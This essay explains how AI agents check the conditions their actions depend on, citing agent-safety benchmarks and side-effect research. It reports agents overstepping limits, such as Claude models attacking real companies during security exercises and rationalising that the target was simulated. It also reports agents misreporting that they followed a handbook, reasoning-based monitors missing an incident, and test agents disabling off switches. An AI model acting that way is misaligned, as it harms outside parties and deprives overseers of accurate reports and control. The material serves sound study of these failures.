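Pushing the box requires the robot to be in Room 2, but that condition isn't on the initial list because going through the door will put the robot there. After each action, PLANEX starts with the final list and works backwards until it finds one whose conditions all hold. If the box is already in Room 1, the robot stops. If the robot is still in Room 1 because it failed to get through the door, it tries again. STRIPS makes a new plan only when no list has all its conditions met.

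This limits what PLANEX has to check. It never checks the colour of the walls, because no remaining action depends on it. But the lists contain only preconditions that a designer wrote down, and PLANEX checks them against the robot's stored description of the world, which may be wrong. A coding agent that monitored its plan to rename "settings.yaml" this way could confirm that the new file exists before restarting the service, but it would not check for a deployment freeze unless somebody had listed "no deployment freeze" as a precondition.

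### When a check is worth its cost

PLANEX could check everything on its lists because they were short. An agent with more possible checks than time can use a simple rule from decision theory, which is to check a condition if:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the condition is false, L is the loss from acting if it is false, and c is the effort of checking. The table applies the rule to the renaming task with invented numbers, measuring L and c in time.

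| What might be wrong | Probability | Loss if the agent acts anyway | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "service.yaml" already exists | 1% | 2 hours | 72 seconds | 2 seconds | Yes |
| A deployment freeze is in force | 3% | 5 hours | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | Yes |
| A colleague is editing the file | 2% | 5 minutes | 6 seconds | 1 minute | No |

The rule assumes that the check would reveal the problem in time to avoid it. If a search of the team's messages finds only half of all freezes, the expected benefit of searching falls by half, to about four and a half minutes, but the search is still worthwhile. The rule also explains why nobody checks for sea monsters. The loss would be severe, but the probability is so close to zero that even a quick look isn't worthwhile.

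Estimating p and L takes effort too, and an agent that did so for every imaginable condition would have the same problem as Dennett's R2D1. Pretraining should help, because the training data describes mistakes people commonly make when they rename files. But the rule can only rank conditions that the agent has identified. Its result also depends on whose losses count. An agent that gives no weight to harm outside its task will skip checks that protect other people, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

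### Judging an action and preparing for one

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents make the checks their actions require. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six fields: customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. For example, if a user asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge and notify the customer, the agent should first identify the charge, verify that it is a duplicate and confirm that it qualifies for a refund.

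The cases follow five protocols:

- **Static judgement (86 cases):** the agent is given a proposed action and decides whether to allow, block or defer it.
- **No action (175 cases):** the agent must investigate far enough to establish why it should not act, and then not act.
- **One action (131 cases):** the agent must gather all the required evidence and then take exactly one correct action.
- **Chain of actions (132 cases):** the agent must take several actions in order, and later ones may need results from earlier ones, such as a refund's reference number.
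- **Branching actions (132 cases):** some actions can happen in any order, while others must wait for earlier ones to finish.

In the last four, the agent has to find the evidence itself. A record called the Evidence Ledger tracks each fact the agent obtains, where it came from and what it describes. Reading that one charge was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts match. A conventional program, not a language model, then checks whether the agent had every required fact before it acted. A correct refund still counts as a failure if the agent issued it before finishing the required checks.

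Lin and colleagues tested five models, each run by two programs, for ten configurations in total. They ran every case three times. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right when run by the program associated with its developer.

| Model and software | Static judgement | No action | One action | Chain | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
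| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

Claude Opus 5 judged nearly all the proposed actions correctly, but succeeded in only about 60% to 66% of the cases where it had to investigate for itself. The next table shows where the agents went wrong. "Stopped too early" is the percentage of no-action runs that ended before the agent had finished investigating. "Acted too early" is the percentage of one-action runs in which the agent tried to act before it had all the evidence, counting only runs in which it tried to act.

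| Model and software | Stopped too early | Acted too early | Succeeded when it acted with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

With complete evidence, the agents almost always took the right action, so most of the failures in the one-action cases came from missed checks. An agent fails a case if it misses a single check, and the average one-action case requires six or seven. If an agent made each of six required checks 93% of the time, and its omissions were independent, it would make all six only 65% of the time. Agents can therefore score low even if they make most of the checks they should.

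The strict scoring would matter less if the required checks were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues had two people review 120 sampled cases, and the reviewers agreed on whether a requirement was necessary 93% of the time. Still, a 60% success rate doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 40% of cases, because some of those actions were correct even though the agent hadn't established that they were.

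To test whether the static cases were simply easier, the researchers turned 100 of the one-action cases into static judgements, with all the evidence supplied. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 95% of them correctly but completed only 52% when it had to investigate and act. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 97% and 28% with one program and 99% and 33% with the other.

Another test gave agents a proposed action in both versions, so in the interactive version they only had to gather evidence and decide whether to allow it. The gap shrank to about five percentage points for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This suggests that agents investigate more thoroughly when asked whether a particular action is permitted. Similarly, Chao and colleagues found that models often took the cyclist's broken leg into account when asked about it but ignored it when planning a commute. The comparison isn't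 exact, though, because this test scored only the final decision, not whether the agent had made every required check.

An agent can know that a condition matters and still not check it, or it can check, find nothing and act anyway. In 43 of the one-action cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. Three models still acted in 47% to 53% of these runs, and in nearly all of them the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Oddly, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases when the user claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, perhaps because the claim drew attention to the fact that the record was missing.

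### Right by luck

Most tests of agents would not detect a skipped check that did no harm. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in simulated conversations with airline customers. In one, a customer asks to cancel a booking and mentions making it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking time. If the customer is right, the final record is correct and the agent passes.

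The researchers found these near misses with software that turns a company's written policy into short programs, each of which tests whether an action is allowed. For every change an agent had made, they ran the relevant program and noted which facts the program looked up. They counted a near miss if at least one of those facts was something the agent had not obtained, by any means, earlier in the conversation. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the successful conversations that involved a change contained a near miss.

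Later tests in *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of whole conversations. An ordinary agent lacked a required fact for 25.4% of its changes in successful airline tasks and 47.6% in successful retail tasks. A system that guides the agent through the whole procedure reduced these figures to 15.6% and 34.7%.

These agents rely on the reasonable assumption that most customers tell the truth. But if one customer in 50 gives the wrong date and a mistaken refund costs the airline $400, the expected loss is $8 per cancellation, while looking up the booking costs almost nothing. The assumption also stops being reliable as soon as people learn that they can get a discount or a refund by lying.

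An agent can also act wrongly when it has the facts. In one case from *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long instructions, the agent should have put an employee's departure on hold and referred it to a person. In every trial examined, GPT-5.5 instead revoked the employee's access, requested their final pay and announced the departure to colleagues, although it had retrieved every fact it needed to decide correctly. SafeActBench's near-perfect scores for agents with complete evidence don't show that an agent will hold back when the evidence is against acting, because those scores come from cases where acting was correct.

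Other agents in the *HANDBOOK.md* tests skipped a check and then acted as if it had passed. In nearly every failed run, the agent finished by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, so a manager who read only these reports would not have known that checks had been skipped.

### Medical records with pages missing

Sometimes an agent makes the right check and gets an answer that only looks complete. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, analysed 142 failed tasks, with 3,656 turns between agents and their tools, and identified the first step that went wrong in each. They sorted the failures into six types:

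- The agent did not find all the information it needed.
- It lost track of where it was, for example by working in the wrong folder.
- It made a mistake in comparing, sorting or calculating from tool results.
- It broke a rule of the business, or wrongly believed that a rule forbade a valid action.
- It did not follow the user's instructions.
- It ran out of turns or text.

The first two types, which the researchers call exploration failures, made up 27% to 30% of the total, depending on the model. In the medical tasks, a tool for reading patients' records returned only some of them by default. The agents often did not realise this and went on as if they had the patient's whole history. Incomplete searches like these caused at least 90% of the failures in the medical tasks.

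Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. In a set of 30 medical tasks, this and related changes reduced GPT-4.1's failures due to incomplete searches from ten to zero, although four tasks then failed because the agent ran out of turns or text. Across all five kinds of task, changing the tools but not the models raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5%. The models are now old, but a newer one would also have trouble if a tool gave no sign that it had left something out.

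The medical agents could have asked whether there were more records. Once the tool supplied the answer unprompted, they no longer had to think of the question. The error message during a deployment freeze works the same way.

### Checks that software can make

Some checks take so little computation that a program can run them before every action. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied mistakes that produce no error message, using 640 edits to 224 code files. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. If somebody adds a line near the top before the edit takes effect, the agent replaces the wrong lines and the software reports success. When a file was shifted by one line in Althoubi's tests, edits based on line numbers silently damaged it 99.1% of the time.

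An agent can instead quote the code it wants to replace. The editing program then makes the change only if it finds an exact match. These edits never changed the wrong place in the main tests, but they often failed when the file's spacing or position had changed. Allowing approximate matches raised the success rate in those cases from 17.6% to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% were silent errors. For edits with several parts, silent errors rose to 39%. Althoubi's own program accepts approximate matches only under stricter conditions and rejects uncertain ones. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

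The same study tested a checker for commands that agents type into a computer, using 9,930 commands. The checker tests whether the command is well formed, the program it calls is installed and the program accepts the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it returned no result for one ambiguous kind of option, it wrongly flagged only 7% and caught just as many errors. It usually took less than three milliseconds per command, so by the cost rule it is worth running nearly every time.

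A different kind of check is useful after an action whose result is unclear. An agent may send a customer a welcome message but get an error because the server's reply was lost. If the agent assumes the message failed and tries again, the customer gets two. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a program that first checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it did not. Retries also carry a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request.

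When faults were frequent, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on a customer task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the labels. Each condition also had only 25 runs. In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for those that checked and then retried if necessary. With so few runs, this doesn't show that retrying is harmful, but checking clearly accounted for most of the benefit.

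All these programs depend on somebody stating a condition that software can test. The command that renames "settings.yaml" passes Althoubi's checks because it is well formed, the program exists and its options are valid. It would pass even if it overwrote another file or broke a freeze. Althoubi says explicitly that the checker does not judge whether the intended change is correct. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also wrote the success conditions for each task by hand, and their program can still be wrong if it reads an out-of-date record.

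Checking actions one at a time also misses policy violations that arise only from their combination, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. Suppose a company requires approval for refunds over $100 and limits each customer to $500 in refunds a year. An agent that gives one customer six $90 refunds in a year complies with the approval rule each time, but the total of $540 exceeds the annual limit. A programmer can prevent this by adding a running total, but has to think of the problem first.

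A trained model could in principle notice conditions that nobody wrote into a program. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge each action before it takes effect, using only what the agent knows at that point. Adding the critic to a small agent they had also trained raised the agent's success rate on airline tasks from 9.5% to 20.5%. It made almost no difference on retail tasks, and success on remote healthcare tasks fell from 37.5% to 32.5%. The models had only about 8 billion weights each, but the researchers note that even leading models struggle to judge whether an action in a long task is wrong. The hardest conditions for any checker are those that depend on what people would want, because people may never have stated them.

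### When the simulation was real

Sometimes an agent has plenty of evidence about a condition but still acts on a false assumption about it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each test was a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

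In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model saw many signs that it was on the real internet but usually described them as part of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

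By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing, and that they also behaved recklessly, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were each shown one tool result without the earlier text, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. This gap is one piece of evidence for bias, but it probably overstates the bias, because the copies answered a direct question and had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Still, evidence against a simulation kept accumulating, and Mythos 5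 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

The evidence for recklessness is stronger. Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added clues that the system was real. The clues raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. If the false belief had been the only cause, correcting it should have changed what the model did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route.

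In another replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%, or even less. Under the cost rule, even a 1% chance would have justified stopping to check, because continuing risked a break-in at a company that had not agreed to take part, while stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished.

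The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so checking this one condition might have prevented the harm. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although in most replays it continued.

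Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch also worked best just before it acted. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest text in its context window, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave on a real network.

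Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. That safeguard does not depend on the model's conclusions about its environment.

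## Formal methods for avoiding side effects

The outside systems that the Claude models broke into were not part of the exercise the models were trying to complete. Such a break-in is an extreme case of a side effect, a change an agent causes that its stated goal did not call for. AI safety researchers were looking for general ways to prevent side effects years before people used language models as agents, and some noticed a resemblance to the frame problem.

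*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption. The paper suggests that a designer who asks for task X usually means something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

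They add in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) spell out the comparison in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. McCarthy and Hayes seemed to need a long list of frame axioms, and the robot's designer seems to need an equally long list of penalties, one for each thing the robot should leave unchanged.

### What will change and what should change

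The lists serve different purposes, however, because the frame problem is about predicting what an action will leave unchanged, while side-effect research is about what people want the agent to leave unchanged. The table shows four things that might happen when the robot moves the box.

| | People don't mind | People mind |
|---|---|---|
| The robot foresees the change | The box leaves a clear patch of floor behind | The vase breaks |
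| The robot does not foresee the change | The wheels leave faint tracks in the carpet | The vibration shakes a cup off a shelf next door |

If a robot could predict every effect of its actions, the bottom row would be empty. The robot would still break the vase, even though it predicted the breakage, because nothing in its goal counts against that. A robot that knew everything people care about would go round the vase but still shake the cup off the shelf, because it would not predict that the cup would fall.

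Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, make the same distinction with the example of a robot that scratches a wall and may observe the scratch without knowing that anyone objects to it. They list the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons why an agent's model of the world is incomplete, so these classical problems do cause some side effects, but better prediction alone would not have prevented the damage to the vase.

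### Counting what changed

The methods are easiest to compare in a very small world. Suppose a robot in a room of six squares has to get from the top left square to the top right, with a vase in between.

| Robot | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty |

The robot moves one square at a time and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. The short route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the long route through the bottom row takes four and leaves it intact. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. The short route therefore scores 8 and the long one 6, so without a further penalty the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

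The simplest remedy is to count changes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) does this for planners that use the STRIPS format, in which a state is a list of the fluents that are true. It counts a fluent as a side effect if the plan changed it and the goal did not specify that change. The planner looks for a plan with as few side effects as possible.

Suppose the fluents are the robot's position and whether the vase is intact. Both routes have one harmless side effect, the change in the robot's position. The short route also breaks the vase, so the planner chooses the long route, which has fewer side effects. STRIPS can already predict these effects using the sleeping dog strategy, so the planner needs the count only to choose between the routes.

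Counting treats all changes alike, though. A planner that could save a cup only by moving three chairs would break the cup.

### Keeping other states within reach

Breaking a vase is worse than moving a chair partly because nobody can undo the damage. Some researchers therefore penalise an agent for making it impossible to return to the starting state. This works in the six-square room, but Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a robot that has to make an omelette. Once it breaks the eggs, it can't restore the kitchen, so it incurs the full penalty and has no reason to avoid further damage. She calls this the "what the hell effect".

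Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a finer measure. It considers every possible state of the world and asks how much harder the agent has made it to get there, compared with a baseline such as the agent having done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. The agent's total reward at each step is its ordinary reward minus β × d, where the designer chooses β.

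The six-square room has 11 possible states. The vase is broken in six of them and intact in only five, because the robot can't stand in the vase's square without breaking it. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 11 states. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, the short route's score falls from 8 to about 3.5, and the long route scores higher, with 6.

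Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a similar world where the robot has to push a box out of its way. The robot cannot undo a push in either direction, but one direction leaves the box stuck in a corner. A penalty based only on whether the robot could return to an earlier state did not distinguish between the two, and the robot pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer path and kept the box movable.

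The measure still responds rather weakly to the amount of damage. Suppose a room contains many vases, and each state records only which are intact. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, breaking a second removes another quarter, and breaking the tenth removes only about 0.1%. A robot that has broken nine vases therefore has little incentive to avoid breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but this requires someone to specify those values.

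### Leaving room for the next task

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They give the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do. In a world without chance, the bonus at the end of the current task is:

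β Σ F(i) γ^N(i)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, N(i) is the number of steps task i would take, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so quicker tasks count for more. If a task has become impossible, its term is zero.

Suppose that each of the 11 states in the small room is equally likely to be the next goal, and ignore travel time. The robot gets the whole bonus if the vase is intact and 6/11 of it if the vase is broken. The difference is 5/11, as before. With a baseline added, the two methods create the same incentives in any deterministic world.

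Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the long list of states with a smaller set of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue those goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could get from auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The scale is the sum of these values when the agent does nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

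In this example, the robot has two auxiliary goals. The first is to stand below the intact vase and water its flowers, and the second is to reach the bottom right corner. Each goal is worth 0.9^n, where n is the number of steps the robot takes to achieve it.

| First move | Watering the flowers | Reaching the corner | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Go right and break the vase | 0 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
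| Go down | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The penalty for moving right is about five times the penalty for moving down. But moving down is penalized too, even though it only brought the robot closer to both goals. Small penalties like this add up over a long route. Turner and colleagues found that movement was heavily penalized when the discount was steep, so they used a discount factor of 0.996 instead of 0.9.

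Their most surprising result was that the auxiliary goals need not be sensible. They generated 30 at random for each trial, and in one test five were enough. An action that wrecks the agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals will often wreck its ability to achieve the one people care about as well.

The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses to deter agents from disabling their off switch. If an agent expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve later. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and agents with such a penalty disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' tests. The full method passed all five tests, while relative reachability passed three.

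But the same rule discourages useful change. Unlocking a storeroom or repairing a broken lift would let the robot do more, so it would be penalized for both. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents never finished the task when λ was above 1.

### Compared with what?

All these penalties compare the present state of the world with a baseline state. Each obvious choice of baseline leads to its own kind of bad behaviour.

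| Baseline | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | It prevents changes that are none of its business | It takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that nobody can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | It undoes its own good work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
| The world if the agent had done nothing at the latest step | It ignores harm that it has already set in motion | It opens a door and leaves, and the wind knocks over a vase |

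The behaviour in the second row is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can avoid further penalties by letting it break. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in 2018, five of eight penalties led to offsetting, and a sixth did some of the time. They recommended combining the stepwise baseline in the third row with a simulation of what would happen next, to catch delayed effects.

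Two years later Krakovna and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline with an example in which an agent has to open its front door to get to the shop. The simulation correctly predicts that the wind will then break a vase. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door brings no benefit. If the agent instead compares the world with one where it never left home, it has a reason to close the door.

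Closing a door the agent opened and putting a vase it saved back on the conveyor belt are formally alike, since both return the world to how it would have been without the agent. People approve only of closing the door because they wanted the vase saved and did not want the door left open, and no choice of baseline contains that information.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee all over the car counts as no damage by comparison.

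The table below gives some of the 2020 results, showing the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the sushi or, in the other worlds, caused a side effect. The last two columns cover puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
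| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method performed perfectly on the puzzles it could finish, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximation could run on the three-box puzzle, but it got about one box stuck per run. These puzzles are tiny compared with a software project, which has far more possible states than any program could list.

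### Which properties count

The penalties also depend on which properties of the world the designer represents. If no fluent records the state of the vase, both routes through the six-square room have one side effect, and the robot takes the short one. Relative reachability fails in the same way, because without that fluent the room has only six states, and the robot can reach all of them whichever route it takes.

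Adding properties can do as much harm as leaving them out. Suppose the designer adds a fluent for each square that is true until the robot first enters it. The short route changes two of these fluents and the long route changes four. Including the earlier side effects, the short route has a total of four and the long route five, so the planner breaks the vase. A planner that uses relative reachability also breaks it, because a visited square can never become unvisited again. The short route leaves 36 states reachable, and the long route leaves only 11.

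This is Fodor's fridgeon difficulty again, because nothing in the formulas excludes the property "never visited", which hardly ever matters but would matter a great deal if the floor were wet cement. Amodei and colleagues noticed a milder version, in which a spinning fan is either a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation.

Random auxiliary goals still depend on a person's choice about how to describe the world. Turner and colleagues assigned random values to the states of their small worlds, but someone had already decided what distinguished one state from another.

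### When people stop building the model

For most of the history of planning, designers had a reason not to worry about side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the same people usually wrote both the model and the goal. These designers included only the fluents that mattered for the task, so the goal could cover everything in the model that anyone cared about. A designer who had to describe by hand what happens when a robot drives into things would probably also have thought to protect the vase.

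Learning the model from data separates these jobs. The person who sets the goal may not know which fluents the model contains, or may misunderstand one, for example by misjudging how small an object has to be before the model classifies it as "small". Untrained users may also expect the system to fill in what they leave out, as another person would. Klassen and colleagues thought this expectation would grow if software began turning ordinary sentences into planning goals. Anyone who gives a language-model agent a one-line instruction is now in roughly that situation.

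Their argument is also hopeful, because a learned model may include vases, carpets and sockets that the user never mentioned, whereas hand-built models often could not describe a side effect at all. A planner can only avoid breaking a vase if its model can represent one. They suggest training models to predict more of an action's effects than any one task needs, and having monitoring programs check for side effects as well as progress towards the goal.

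More vocabulary helps only if the planner can tell which changes are bad, as the unvisited squares show. Klassen and colleagues therefore count the goals that a plan prevents others from achieving. Their example is a robot truck that has to cross a grid to a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. The score for a plan is:

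Σ w(G, i) × [agent i can no longer achieve goal G]

The bracket is 1 if the plan has made the goal impossible and 0 otherwise, and w is the importance of the goal. With every weight set to 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3, because the oil cuts off both animals. The truck can also clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, and the score falls to 1. A planner that only counted oily squares would rank those three no higher than any others.

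They also define a stricter score, which counts the particular routes the animals had planned to take. The cleaner plan scores 2 on this measure, since the raccoon can still get to the fountain but has to go another way. Both scores come closer to what people mean by harm than a count of fluents does. But someone has to list the other agents and what they might want. The researchers did this by hand, though they suggest a system could learn such goals from data.

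### Asking people, and looking at what they have left alone

An agent can also ask people what it may change. In 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a method in which the agent knows it may change certain features of its environment and chooses which of the others to ask about. In the six-square room, one question about the vase would be enough. But the agent can ask only about features its model includes, and people have limited patience for questions.

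People must also decide how much a side effect matters compared with the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback. The agent puts the task first, but can give up a fixed amount of its reward to avoid harm. If the robot can give up 2 points, it will take the long route, but if it can give up only 1, it will break the vase however strongly people object. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for anything dangerous.

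Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) found a way for an agent to learn something about people's preferences without asking questions. They assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence of what they want. Suppose that someone crosses the six-square room once a day, and that a person who didn't care about the vase would break it half the time. The chance of the vase surviving ten days of such carelessness would be 1 in 1,024, so if the agent finds it intact, the person has almost certainly been walking round it.

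To infer what people want from the state of a room, an agent has to predict which things would stay the same by themselves and which stay the same only because people look after them. A vase in a locked cabinet would have survived whether or not anyone cared about it, so its survival is no evidence that anyone did. The agent therefore needs something like the persistence default before it can learn what people want. Conversely, dust on the shelves doesn't show that people want it there, since they may dislike it but not have cleaned yet.

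Shah and colleagues' method also needs the designer to supply the features, and, as Turner and colleagues note, it assumes that the value of a state is a weighted sum of those features. Because the method uses the starting state as its baseline, Krakovna and colleagues would expect it to lead to interference where things change without the agent.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

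Nobody needs to list what an agent should leave alone if agents usually leave it alone anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which they do not. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the system's goal mentions only some of them. The assumptions are roughly these:

- People always want more of each attribute.
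- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The goal rewards more of each attribute it mentions, and nobody ever changes it.
- The system goes on improving its score until it can get no higher.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none of the numbers can fall below zero, the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and its designers tell the system to maximise advertising revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

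| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first everyone is better off, and a designer who stopped measuring then would conclude that the system worked. But the system keeps taking resources from the attributes left out of its objective, and total welfare ends up lower than it was at the start.

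Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could trade a little of it for something that raises the system's score.

This may not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable, but their second theorem covers the cases where it is. For any level of total value, however low, the system will push the world down to that level or below it, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of the kind described above if, and only if, the achievable states that people rate above any given level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people remain equally satisfied. If ever more advertising revenue could make up for any loss of well-being, disaster would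 no longer be guaranteed.

The result reverses the persistence default, because in this model an attribute that nobody mentions falls as far as it can instead of staying the same. The result and the default can both be true, because most actions are not taken by an agent that gains from changing whatever it can. An agent that renames a file gains nothing by altering other files, but an agent under pressure to make a set of tests pass might gain from deleting the ones that fail.

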